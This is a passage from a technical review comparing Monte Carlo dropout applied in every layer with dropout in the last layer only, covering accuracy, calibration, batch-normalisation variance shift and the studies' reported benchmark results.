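Adding depth removes the restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that a network with two hidden layers and no dropout on its inputs can approximate any continuous mean together with any continuous, non-negative variance. Dropout on the last hidden layer alone is enough for this. Two identical features with value h and opposite weights w and −w cancel in the mean but add 2(p/(1 − p))w²h² to the variance, and the layer below can make h large in the gap and small at the data. The rest of the prediction adds little variance if it is spread over many copies of each feature.

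The training loss does not favor such a solution because it contains no term for inputs in the gap. Foong and colleagues tested deeper networks with masks on all hidden layers, and MC dropout often gave a standard deviation between the clusters that was about ten times too small. Adding more layers did not help. Even when they started from weights that gave the right variance in the gap, further training on the usual objective removed that variance.

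Foong and colleagues also tested the practical consequences on a naval propulsion dataset with 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. They started each model with five labelled examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest predictive variance. For the Gaussian process, this reduced the test error (RMSE) to 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random choices. For MC dropout with one hidden layer, the error was 0.69, compared with 0.22 for random choices. Convexity was probably not the main cause, because the points chosen using dropout were sometimes in the middle of the data. They attribute the failure to uncertainty that stayed high in clusters already sampled heavily, which resembles the earlier objection to fixed dropout rates.

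### The cost of repeated passes

The fixed features also make last-layer dropout cheap, because each extra pass repeats only the final multiplication. If the whole network takes m operations and the last layer takes d, Ovadia and colleagues give the cost of T passes as

last-layer dropout: m + d(T − 1)

dropout throughout the network: mT

The network in the earlier example has 647,000 weights, of which 5,000 are in the last layer. If we count one operation per weight and ignore mask generation, last-layer dropout with T = 100 needs 647,000 + 99 × 5,000 = 1,142,000 operations, less than twice as many as a single pass. Dropout throughout the network needs 64.7 million, about 57 times as many as last-layer dropout.

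Dropout in all layers and dropout in only the last layer both require storing just one set of weights, whereas a deep ensemble of T networks requires T sets. Last-layer dropout can also skip the repeated multiplications, because the formulas give the mean and variance of each logit without sampling.

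## Why can dropout in every layer lower accuracy?

With a mask only before the final layer, the average logit over random passes equals the logit from a deterministic pass. Masks further back lack this property, because later layers transform the noise again. They can also make the network harder to train. Accuracy can fall for three separate reasons:

- Training with so many masks produces worse weights.
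- The weights are good, but the deterministic pass of standard dropout is a poor estimate of the average over masks.
- The user adds masks to a network that never trained with them.

Comparing a deterministic pass with an MC average from the same weights helps show whether training or the prediction method lowers accuracy. If the deterministic pass does badly and the MC average does well, the weights are fine. If both do worse than a network trained without dropout, training is the likelier cause, and averaging over masks won't recover the lost accuracy.

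### Six placements in Bayesian SegNet

Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla (2015) ran an early test of dropout placement in *Bayesian SegNet*. Their networks label every pixel of an image. An encoder reduces the image to a coarse map of features, and a decoder expands the map back to full size. Following the theory, they first put dropout after every convolutional layer, but the network learned very slowly. They then compared six lighter placements in SegNet-Basic, which has four encoder units, four decoder units and 64 features per layer. They used CamVid, a set of driving scenes with 367 training images, 233 test images and 11 classes. The dropout rate was 0.5, and MC dropout used 50 passes.

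The table gives three percentages for each test. Global accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label, so large classes such as road and sky dominate it. Class accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the 11 classes. Intersection over union (IoU) is calculated for each class and then averaged. It is the number of pixels that have the class label in both the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the number that have it in either.

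| Masks after | MC dropout: global / class / IoU | Deterministic pass: global / class / IoU | Global accuracy on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no dropout) | – | 82.9 / 62.4 / 46.4 | 94.7 |
| Every encoder unit | 81.6 / 69.4 / 54.0 | 80.6 / 68.9 / 53.4 | 90.6 |
| Every decoder unit | 82.6 / 62.4 / 46.1 | 82.4 / 64.5 / 48.8 | 94.6 |
| Every encoder and decoder unit | 79.8 / 68.8 / 54.0 | 79.9 / 69.0 / 54.2 | 88.9 |
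| The central four units | 81.6 / 70.6 / 55.8 | 81.1 / 70.6 / 55.7 | 90.4 |
| The deepest encoder unit only | 82.7 / 68.9 / 53.2 | 82.9 / 68.9 / 53.1 | 93.3 |
| The last decoder unit, before the classifier | 84.2 / 62.6 / 46.8 | 84.2 / 62.6 / 46.9 | 94.9 |

Kendall and colleagues conclude that dropout after every unit is "too strong a regulariser". The drop in global accuracy supports this. Compared with the network without dropout, it fell from 94.7% to 88.9% on the training data and from 82.9% to 79.8% on the test data. But IoU rose by 7.6 points and class accuracy by 6.4. Stronger support comes from the network with dropout on the central four units, which scored 1.8 points higher on all three measures than the network with dropout after every unit.

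Dropout lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others. With masks on the central units, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 75.1% on buildings and from 72.0% to 68.8% on trees, but rose from 21.0% to 52.0% on road signs and from 42.5% to 69.6% on cyclists. Small and rare objects are probably the easiest to overfit in 367 images, particularly because the training loss gave rare classes extra weight. Whether dropout lowered accuracy depends on whether accuracy is measured over all pixels or on classes such as cyclists.

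The test method mattered much less than the placement of the dropout masks. With masks after every unit, MC averaging and the deterministic pass differed by at most 0.2 points, so the loss in global accuracy came from training. Masks before the classifier gave the highest global accuracy but left IoU almost unchanged. The table has no error bars, and differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

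### Are early layers too fragile for dropout?

Kendall and colleagues suggest that dropout masks don't belong in the early layers. These layers detect edges and corners, which should be much the same in any good model, so fixed weights may suit them better than random ones. This is somewhat plausible, because when a mask removes an edge in an early layer, every later layer has to work without it.

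Their own table gives the idea little support. Masks on all four encoder units, including the earliest, raised IoU from 46.4% to 54.0%, while masks on all four decoder units did not improve it under MC averaging. The central placement did beat the full one, but the full one adds masks to both the first encoder units and the last decoder units, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them did the harm.

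Damage to low-level features may matter in particular networks, but it doesn't work as a general explanation, because two later studies found evidence against it. *Rate-In* (2024), which adjusts dropout rates in networks after training, found the decoder more sensitive than the encoder when segmenting medical scans. The paper suggests that the uniform dark background of MRI scans reduces the effect of early dropout masks, and that there is less opportunity to compensate for noise in late layers. In *Dropout Universality*, Fernandez Sarmiento (2026) kept the average dropout rate fixed and varied where dropout was applied. Concentrating it near the input tended to work better than spreading it evenly, most consistently in plain fully connected networks.

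### Fewer units for the same job

A simpler reason is that dropout reduces the network's capacity. At p = 0.5, a layer with 64 features has about 32 active in any one pass. Between two masked layers, a pass uses only about a quarter of the weights, because a weight is used only when the units at both ends are kept. A network with far more units than it needs still has enough left, but a small one may underfit, meaning it can't fit even the real patterns in the training data.

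Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, found that test error tended to grow with the dropout rate when they trained networks with dropout on eight public regression datasets. The networks had a single hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the largest dataset, and the 15 dropout rates ranged from 0.001 to 0.5. Networks trained without dropout, with masks applied only for prediction, were more accurate on average, though not on every dataset. This is surprising, because one would expect a network to cope better with masks it has trained with. In networks this small, training with masks apparently reduced accuracy more than applying them only at prediction.

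The rate matters in larger networks too. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) applied a dropout mask after every batch normalisation layer of a convolutional network, during both training and prediction. Accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%. Using p = 0.5 everywhere, as Bayesian SegNet did, is therefore a harsh test of all-layer dropout.

### How noise builds up through the layers

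The effect of even a low dropout rate can add up over many layers. At p = 0.1, a single path from input to output through 20 masked layers stays intact with probability 0.9²⁰ = 0.12. This probability overstates the effect on the network, which has a vast number of paths. If 512 units carry the same feature and the next layer adds them up, dropping a tenth of them at random changes the sum by a standard deviation of 1.5%. Twenty such layers would bring this to about 7%.

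Dropout cuts the output off from the input only if it removes every path between them. *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* (2025) proves that learning then fails completely, and that this failure becomes likely if a network grows deeper without enough training time to make up for it. It is very unlikely in ordinary networks. At p = 0.5, the probability of dropping all the units in a 50-unit layer is about 10⁻¹⁵.

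The more realistic problem is that the signal gets through but noise overwhelms it. Width protects against this only if the units carry redundant information, which they don't in a network with fresh random weights. Fernandez Sarmiento analyses very wide networks before any training, building on *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016). With a common random initialisation and no biases, each masked ReLU layer multiplies the variance of the features by 1/(1 − p), so twenty layers at p = 0.1 multiply it by about 8.

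The noise also makes it harder to tell inputs apart. Let c be the correlation between the features in two passes with independent masks. For ReLU layers without biases, the next layer has

c′ = (1 − p) × [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π

Two passes on the same image start at c = 1, and two passes on unrelated images start at c = 0. At p = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Masked layers | Same image | Unrelated images |
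|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

After ten layers, two views of one image are hardly more alike than views of two different images. Schoenholz and colleagues found that random networks can be trained only if information can travel through them, and that dropout strongly limits how deep a trainable network can be.

This theory describes untrained networks, and it overstates the problem for many real ones. Training can build the missing redundancy. Residual networks also add each block's input back to its output, so the signal can bypass any masks inside the block. The theory still explains why a plain deep network with masks everywhere may learn slowly from the start, as Kendall and colleagues observed.

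### LeNet with masks everywhere

A 2015 experiment by Gal and Ghahramani is the clearest case of good weights and a bad test-time average. They trained three versions of LeNet, one without dropout, one with dropout only in the fully connected part at the end, and one with dropout after every convolutional and fully connected layer. Both dropout versions used a rate of 0.5. They trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with wider layers for CIFAR-10, and tested each dropout network both with a deterministic pass and by averaging 50 random passes.

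On both datasets, the all-layer network did very badly with the deterministic pass, worse than the network with no dropout. When Gal and Ghahramani averaged over masks, the same weights gave the lowest error. The high error therefore came from the deterministic shortcut at test time, not from training. The results are plotted as error curves during training, so they show that averaging helped but not exactly by how much.

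They also trained on less data, with the dropout rate still at 0.5. With a quarter of MNIST (15,000 images), the network with dropout only at the end began to overfit, while the all-layer network kept a lower error. With 1,875 images, both overfitted. The all-layer network predicted with 10 random passes and the other with a deterministic pass, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the extra dropout layers.

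The gains shrank in stronger networks. Gal and Ghahramani took three published CIFAR-10 models that already had dropout between some of their layers, and averaged 100 passes:

| Model | Error, deterministic pass | Error, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Network in network | 10.43% | 10.27 ± 0.05% |
| Deeply supervised network | 9.37% | 9.32 ± 0.02% |
| Deeply supervised network, augmented data | 7.95% | 7.71 ± 0.09% |

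The same kinds of model did not improve on ImageNet. Gal and Ghahramani speculate that such a large dataset leaves less overfitting to prevent. They didn't test the all-layer LeNet on ImageNet, so we can't learn much from this result about dropout in every layer.

### Why the deterministic pass misses the average

A deterministic pass feeds each layer the average of its inputs over dropout masks. The result equals the layer's average output if the layer is linear, but can differ from it otherwise.

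Suppose a ReLU unit receives contributions of 1 and −1 from two features, with p = 0.5. The deterministic sum is 0, so the output is 0. Dropout either doubles or removes each contribution. The sum is 2 when only the positive contribution survives, and the output is 0 in the other three cases, so the average output is 0.5. A ReLU's average output over masks is never smaller than its output for the average input, so these errors all have the same sign and don't cancel within a layer.

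Gal and Ghahramani suspect that pooling worsens the problem. Max pooling keeps the largest value in a small window of neighbouring positions. Suppose a window holds four values of 1, and dropout with p = 0.5 acts on them before pooling. At least one value survives in 15 of the 16 possible masks and is doubled to 2, so the average maximum is 1.875, while a deterministic pass gives 1. After two such layers, the features in a deterministic pass would be little more than a quarter of the size that the rest of the network was trained on. The error disappears if one value dominates the window. For values of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average maximum and the deterministic result are both 1. Neighbouring positions in an image often have similar values, so large errors are at least plausible in LeNet.

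Warde-Farley and colleagues used small networks without convolutions or pooling, which may be why the deterministic pass did about as well there as the average it approximates.

A regression experiment suggests that the error can occur without pooling in a deeper network. In *Characterizing Monte Carlo Dropout to Quantify Uncertainty in Trained Neural Networks*, Luna, Luna and Figueiredo trained a network with five hidden layers of 1,000 to 2,000 ReLU units to predict house prices in California. They trained it at a dropout rate of p = 0.5 and then made predictions at rates from 0.1 to 0.9. The test error was lowest at rates of 0.4 to 0.6, close to the training rate, where it was below the error of a deterministic pass. At higher rates it rose and eventually exceeded the deterministic error. For one district with a true value of $178,000, the average prediction was $111,000 at p = 0.1, $158,000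 at 0.5 and $214,000 at 0.8. The masks evidently shifted the centre of the predictions as well as widening their spread.

### The conflict with batch normalisation

LeNet predates batch normalisation, which most later convolutional networks use. During training, a batch normalisation layer takes each feature, subtracts its mean over the current batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of the means and variances, and it uses these fixed values at test time. The trouble is that dropout changes the variance, so values recorded with masks on are wrong when the masks are off. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, worked out the size of the mismatch. (Their p is the probability of keeping a unit, so the formulas here convert it.)

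Let x be a feature with mean c and variance v. In training, the next layer receives sx, where s is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. Then

E[sx] = c

E[(sx)²] = (c² + v) / (1 − p)

Var[sx] = (c² + v) / (1 − p) − c² = (v + pc²) / (1 − p)

For a feature with mean zero, this is v/(1 − p), so at p = 0.5 the recorded variance is twice the variance at test time. The gap is wider when the mean is not zero. For example, a standard normal variable passed through a ReLU has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, and dropout at p = 0.5 multiplies that variance by almost 2.5.

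Batch normalisation then divides by too large a number at test time. In the zero-mean case, its output has a variance of 1 − p instead of the 1 it had in training. The smaller output causes errors at the next non-linear function. It would do no harm in a purely linear network, because it is exactly the average over masks. At p = 0.5, a normalised feature has a standard deviation of 1 in training and 0.71 at test time. If it is normally distributed, its average after a ReLU falls from 0.40 to 0.28. The next layer then receives inputs with the wrong mean as well as the wrong variance, and the errors pass on through the network.

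Li and colleagues tested this on four image classifiers at p = 0.5. The table gives their error rates on CIFAR-100, averaged over five training runs, with the masks off at test time. For the "re-estimated" column, they passed the training data through the trained network again with the masks off and updated only the batch normalisation statistics.

| Network | No dropout | Mask before the last batch normalisation of each block | Same, re-estimated | Mask before the last convolution of each block | Last-layer dropout |
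|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-110 | 23.73 | 32.45 | 26.57 | 25.50 | 23.76 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 17.78 | 19.04 | 18.24 | 19.33 | 18.26 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 19.17 | 21.08 | 20.70 | 19.48 | 19.25 |
| DenseNet-BC | 22.58 | 31.45 | 26.98 | 25.00 | 23.49 |

Re-estimating the statistics, which changes no weights, removed about two thirds of PreResNet's extra error and half of DenseNet's, but only a fifth of Wide ResNet's. The mismatch was therefore a large cause in PreResNet and DenseNet, but not the only one, because their errors were still 3 to 4 points higher than without dropout. Worse training is the obvious candidate for the rest.

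Last-layer dropout avoids the conflict because no batch normalisation comes after it. At p = 0.5, all four networks had error within a point of the baseline. At p = 0.1, three of them had slightly lower error than the baseline.

### When width helps

Wide ResNet suffered less than PreResNet and DenseNet, and Li and colleagues attribute this to its wide layers. When a weight layer stands between the mask and the batch normalisation, each output sums many masked inputs. If the inputs are correlated and the weights tend to share a sign, the signals reinforce one another while the noise partly averages out. For zero-mean inputs with correlation ρ, their formula simplifies to

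training variance / test variance = 1 + [p / (1 − p)] / [1 + ρ(K − 1)]

where K is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues measured an average K of 2.9 in PreResNet and 52.7 in Wide ResNet. With p = 0.5 and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the ratio would be 1.72 in the first and 1.09 in the second.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *How to Use Dropout Correctly on Residual Networks with Batch Normalization*, object that width alone doesn't achieve this. If the weights average zero, as they do at a standard initialisation, K stays near 1 regardless of the number of weights. Their simulations with 128 to 2,048 units confirm that extra width has little effect in that case. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results because they measured trained weights, for which K did grow with width.

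Kim and colleagues think the position within a residual block matters more. They tried a mask in each of eight positions, again with masks off at test time, and averaged three runs. PreResNet-110 classified 73.5% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly without dropout. Accuracy fell to 18.3% with a mask at the entrance of every block, where it also masks the connection that carries the input around the block. Masks inside the block but before its last batch normalisation lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Masks after that point raised it slightly, up to 74.0%. In those later positions, the block adds its masked output to an unmasked input before the next batch normalisation, which reduces the change in variance.

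The collapse was also worse in the deeper network. The same mask at the entrance lowered accuracy by 18.8 points in a 50-layer network and by 55.2 points in the 110-layer one. Every network with a mask in this experiment could loosely be called a "dropout network", but the masks' effects ranged from a small benefit to near-total failure.

### Does keeping the masks on remove the mismatch?

In principle, MC dropout avoids the variance mismatch between dropout and batch normalisation. *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization* (2016) points out that the variances batch normalisation records during training are accurate while dropout is active and too large only once it stops. MC dropout keeps it active, so the variance in each random pass matches the recorded values, which don't need to be re-estimated. Re-estimating them with dropout off would create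 the opposite mismatch, because the masked passes would then have more variance than the new estimates.

There is little direct evidence, and some of it goes against the variance argument. Li and colleagues and Kim and colleagues tested only with masks off, so their results don't show how much accuracy MC averaging would recover. For Bayesian SegNet, Kendall and colleagues got better results from statistics computed without masks than from statistics computed with dropout sampling, the opposite of what the variance argument predicts. They give no figures, and it isn't clear whether the preference held for the MC average, the deterministic pass or both. If the networks in their table used the unmasked statistics, the random passes ran with the wrong variances, which might partly explain why MC averaging gained so little there.

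*Effective and Efficient Dropout for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) recommends another possible remedy, group normalisation, which computes its statistics afresh from each input and so has no stored variance to go wrong. But computing fresh statistics also creates a bias. Ellmen, Errington and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting the Dropout-LayerNorm Expectation Gap Improves Protein Structure Models*, studied layer normalisation, which rescales all the features of one input by their common standard deviation. Dropout raises that standard deviation by a factor of 1/√(1 − p) when the features average zero, so the normalised features shrink by √(1 − p) on average. They don't shrink when the masks are off, so the deterministic pass overshoots the average over masks.

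At p = 0.1 the predicted overshoot is 5.4%. In ABB3, a network that predicts the structure of antibodies, Ellmen and colleagues measured an overshoot of 5.6% in the first step that moves each part of the protein into place. Even one random pass was more accurate than the deterministic pass. Averaging more passes reduced the error further, and the improvement levelled off at about 30 passes. A formula that shrinks the normalised features by the right amount did about as well in a single pass, and lowered the error over the whole structure by 13%. Keeping the masks on clearly removed the bias in this case, but the formula needed less computation.

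*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in common transformer designs, which apply dropout before normalisation. Applying dropout after normalisation instead, just before the linear layer, leaves the average input to the next non-linear function unchanged.

### Masks added after training

Some users add dropout masks to a finished network to get uncertainty estimates without retraining it, which Ledda and colleagues call dropout injection. Training without dropout doesn't push the network to spread information over several units, so losing one can change the prediction a great deal. Brosse and colleagues give a related explanation based on sharp minima, which are narrow regions of weights with low training loss.

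Injection worked well in the small regression networks described earlier, but it was much more fragile in a convolutional network that estimates the size of a crowd. Ledda and colleagues added masks before every convolution except the first. The error grew exponentially over the range of rates they had used for the small networks, so they restricted the rate to between 0.001 and 0.01. Within that range, the error rose on three of five datasets. It fell slightly on the other two, but began to rise there too at higher rates.

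Such low rates protect accuracy but leave hardly any spread between passes. Ledda and colleagues therefore multiply every variance by a constant,

C = average of (squared error / variance)

which they compute on validation data. If the squared errors are typically 100 times as large as the variances, C is about 100. This greatly improved the likelihood scores, but in most cases the crowd-counting intervals remained poorly calibrated: the share of true values they contained differed from the stated share by more than 30 percentage points on average. A second adjustment of C brought the two closer, at a small cost in likelihood.

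A network can be unprepared for masks even if it was trained with dropout at first. According to Ellmen and colleagues, ImmuneBuilder, another antibody model, trains with a dropout rate of 10% and then finishes training at zero. This removes the bias in its deterministic predictions, but the final weights have adapted to a network without masks, so anyone who switches masks back on for MC dropout is in effect injecting them.

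## What do direct comparisons of the two variants find?

In most image and sequence classification studies that average over masks at test time, all-layer and last-layer dropout differ in accuracy by half a percentage point or less on ordinary test data. The effects on uncertainty are larger and less consistent. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, all-layer dropout scored better on every measure, but on corrupted ImageNet images, it was better calibrated but had a worse Brier score. Few of these studies change only the placement of dropout, so some of the gaps may have other causes.

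### Accuracy on ordinary test data

Brosse and colleagues continued training their already trained networks with dropout, either in the last layer alone or throughout the network. The network was fully connected with hidden layers of 512 and 20 units for MNIST, and a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the version with dropout throughout, they applied a dropout mask after each max-pooling layer and before each dense layer, so most of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers had no mask directly before them. They considered dropout rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 but do not report which they selected.

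| Dataset | Measure | No dropout | Last-layer dropout | All-layer dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Accuracy | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| | AURC | 0.0017 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 93.6% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| | AURC | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.0071 |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| | AURC | 0.0925 | 0.0910 | 0.0959 |

Last-layer dropout stayed within 0.2 points of the original network's accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as the theory suggests it should. All-layer dropout was 0.4 points more accurate than last-layer dropout on MNIST, but 0.4 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

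These gaps are small enough that chance could explain some of them. Each test set has 10,000 images, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000), or about 0.46 points. If the two networks had been tested on separate images, the CIFAR-100 gap would have a standard error of 0.65 points, which is larger than the gap. By the same calculation, the CIFAR-10 gap is 1.1 standard errors and the MNIST gap is about 2.

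However, both networks classified the same images, so the comparison is more precise than this calculation implies. If exactly one of the two CIFAR-100 networks was right on 400 images, for example, the gap of 50 images would have a standard error of about 20, and the choice of test images would be unlikely to explain it. Brosse and colleagues do not report how often the networks disagreed. They also ran each method only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

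Another reason for doubt is that the masks may not have caused the gaps. The same experiment included three methods without dropout: averaging snapshots from further ordinary training, doing the same with added noise, and refitting on resampled data. Each had a last-layer and a whole-network version. On MNIST, all three were more accurate when they retrained the whole network, and the ordinary snapshots reached 98.5%, slightly above all-layer dropout. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all three were less accurate when they did so. Their accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 1.0 to 3.0 points, compared with 0.5 points for dropout. Retraining the earlier layers may therefore explain both the gain on MNIST and the losses on CIFAR.

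Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, avoided this problem by using the same trained networks for both placements. Their convolutional networks predict which proteins bind to a stretch of DNA or RNA. They trained these networks at p = 0.25 with three dropout masks, one after each of two pooling layers and one on the 250 features that enter the final layer. At test time they ran 100 passes with either all three masks on or only the last one, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

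On simulated DNA sequences, accuracy was 94.9% with all the masks on and 95.0% with only the last. The two settings gave equal accuracy on real RNA sequences (97.3%) and in a small classifier of cell types with two masks at p = 0.3 (99.0%). Raising the rate at test time to 0.5 in all layers, twice the training rate, lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on the simulated DNA and 0.3 points on the RNA. Once a network has trained with all its masks, which ones stay on seems to have little effect on accuracy, at least at the training rate. The experiment cannot show whether training with masks everywhere had already lowered accuracy, because every network trained that way.

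### Ranking errors, and the sharp-minima explanation

In Brosse and colleagues' experiments, AURC followed the same pattern as accuracy. All-layer dropout had an AURC nearly 50% lower than last-layer dropout on MNIST, but 9% higher on CIFAR-10 and 5% higher on CIFAR-100.

Lower accuracy accounts for only part of the CIFAR-100 gap. For an error rate r, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of about

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

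which is 0.0486 for last-layer dropout and 0.0503 for all-layer dropout. Subtracting these leaves 0.0424 and 0.0456, so roughly two thirds of the gap comes from worse ranking. Without dropout the remainder was 0.0439, which lies between the two. The benefit of last-layer dropout over an ordinary softmax was therefore very small here.

For both dropout placements and on every dataset, the highest averaged probability ranked errors better than the standard deviation across passes did, even though obtaining that spread is the main reason for running MC dropout. With all-layer dropout on CIFAR-100, the AURC was 0.096 with the averaged probability and 0.112 with the standard deviation.

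Brosse and colleagues attribute the difference between MNIST and CIFAR to the shape of the training loss. MNIST is easy, so many different sets of features solve it, and the loss is fairly flat around the trained weights. Masks in the earlier layers can therefore vary the features without spoiling correct predictions. They suspect that training on harder tasks ends in a sharp minimum, where even nearby weights give much poorer features. Masks throughout the network then disturb the learned features, and the network becomes less confident about some images that it had classified correctly with high confidence. Last-layer dropout keeps the learned features and varies only how the network uses them.

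Their histograms of confidence fit this account. On MNIST, training the whole network spread out the confidence of wrong predictions and left that of correct ones almost unchanged. On CIFAR-100 it spread out both, which makes errors harder to pick out. But the histograms come from snapshots of ordinary training, not from dropout, and the study did not measure how sharp the minima were. The explanation is plausible for masks added to a finished network, but less relevant to networks trained with masks from the beginning, because that training can find weights that the masks disrupt less.

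The wider spread improved calibration. For the same snapshot method on CIFAR-100, the whole-network version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.096, compared with 0.18 for the last-layer version. However, training the whole network worsened the ranking of errors.

ImageNet was too large to repeat the full comparison, so they took the 4,032 features from a pretrained NASNet, added one, two or three dense layers of the same width, and put dropout in every added layer. The table compares the AURC with and without dropout in the added layers.

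| Dense layers added | AURC without dropout | AURC with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.093 |

Dropout helped each time, but the second mask brought only a modest gain and the third brought none. Since each extra mask came with an extra layer, the experiment does not isolate the effect of masks. The three methods without dropout achieved similar reductions. The main limitation is that the NASNet itself never had a mask, so the result concerns one, two or three masks near the output and is not evidence on all-layer dropout for ImageNet.

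A more recent comparison also favours late masks for finding errors. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) measures how well uncertainty separates wrongly labelled parts of an image from correctly labelled ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.77 with one mask before the final convolution, 0.76 with masks after each decoder block and 0.72 with masks after each encoder block. The encoder masks produced more uncertainty, but their noise passed through the whole decoder and spread over regions where the network made few errors. These figures come from an appendix that justifies a design choice, and the 0.01 difference between the top two scores is too small to be conclusive. The masks also drop whole feature maps, which is coarser than dropping single units.

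### Corrupted photographs

Ovadia and colleagues trained their networks with dropout masks from the start and tested them on data that differed from the training data. For images, they used a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. They altered the test images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five intensities. They averaged each dropout prediction over 128 passes. They also tested an ensemble of ten networks, and temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant chosen on ordinary validation data.

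The published tables give quartiles over the corrupted versions of each test set. These are the medians:

| Data | Measure | No dropout | Temperature scaling | Last-layer dropout | All-layer dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Brier score | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.416 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| | NLL | 1.120 | 0.871 | 1.086 | 0.771 | 0.653 |
| | ECE | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.136 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
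| ImageNet | Brier score | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
| | NLL | 2.912 | 2.837 | 2.858 | 3.046 | 2.446 |
| | ECE | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.032 |

(The paper defines the Brier score with a division by the number of classes. With ten classes, that version could never exceed 0.2, so the tables must contain the undivided sum.)

On CIFAR-10, all-layer dropout did much better than last-layer dropout on all three measures, at the median and both quartiles. Last-layer dropout performed similarly to no dropout. Compared with no dropout, its Brier score was slightly lower at the median and upper quartile but higher at the lower quartile, and its ECE was higher at all three quantiles.

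On ImageNet, the ordering depends on the measure. All-layer dropout had the lowest ECE of the three single networks without temperature scaling, and also the highest Brier score and NLL. The Brier score makes it possible to see how both can be true, because it splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

The uncertainty term depends only on how common each class is, so it is the same for every method. Reliability measures miscalibration, and resolution measures how far the predictions for different inputs move from the overall class frequencies in the right direction. If calibration improves and the total still gets worse, resolution must have fallen. ECE is not the same quantity as reliability, but both measure miscalibration. All-layer dropout apparently made the ImageNet network better calibrated but less able to tell the classes apart.

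Two differences between the experiments could explain why the total score improved on CIFAR-10 and worsened on ImageNet. First, ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, which fits Gal and Ghahramani's suggestion that dropout has less overfitting to prevent on ImageNet. Second, Ovadia and colleagues tuned the dropout rate for log-likelihood on every dataset except ImageNet. A lower rate, or one better suited to the network's depth, might have prevented the worse score.

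Last-layer dropout and temperature scaling had almost identical median scores on ImageNet, with Brier scores of 0.723 and 0.726 and ECEs of 0.071 and 0.072. One would expect this if last-layer dropout mainly softens confidence and rarely changes the predicted class. Temperature scaling can do much the same with a single constant fitted after training, without repeated passes. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling did clearly better than last-layer dropout.

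The ensemble had the best Brier score and NLL on both datasets. Its median Brier score was lower than that of all-layer dropout by 0.050 on CIFAR-10 and 0.087 on ImageNet. All-layer dropout matched the ensemble only in ECE on CIFAR-10, and even there the ensemble did better under the more severe corruptions, with an upper quartile of 0.110 compared with 0.174. The ensemble's extra parameters do not seem to explain its advantage. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the CIFAR-10 networks, with and without dropout, accuracy and calibration did not improve at medium or high levels of corruption.

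### Where the summary is stronger than the tables

The paper's text states that last-layer dropout performs worse than the plain network on shifted data, but in its ImageNet tables, last-layer dropout scores better at every quartile of all three measures. The CIFAR-10 results are mixed, as described above.

The text also states that all-layer dropout "consistently performed better than temperature scaling and last layer methods". The tabulated scores support this for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they support it only for ECE, not for the Brier score or NLL at any quartile. The statement may also be based on the plots of accuracy and entropy.

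The tables include only corrupted images, so they do not show how the two placements compare on ordinary test data, and they do not report accuracy. The labels on the NLL quartiles for CIFAR-10 also seem to be reversed. For the plain network, the 25th percentile is listed as 2.356 and the 75th as 0.578, but a 75th percentile cannot be lower than a 25th. Swapping the labels would not change the median.

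### Advertising, text and unfamiliar classes

Ovadia and colleagues also tested a network with three hidden layers that predicts clicks on advertisements, using 37 million examples from the company Criteo. They simulated a shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical features with random values. The median Brier score was 0.385 without dropout, 0.379 with last-layer dropout, 0.373 with all-layer dropout and 0.366 for the ensemble, but all-layer dropout did better than the ensemble when they replaced more than 60% of the values.

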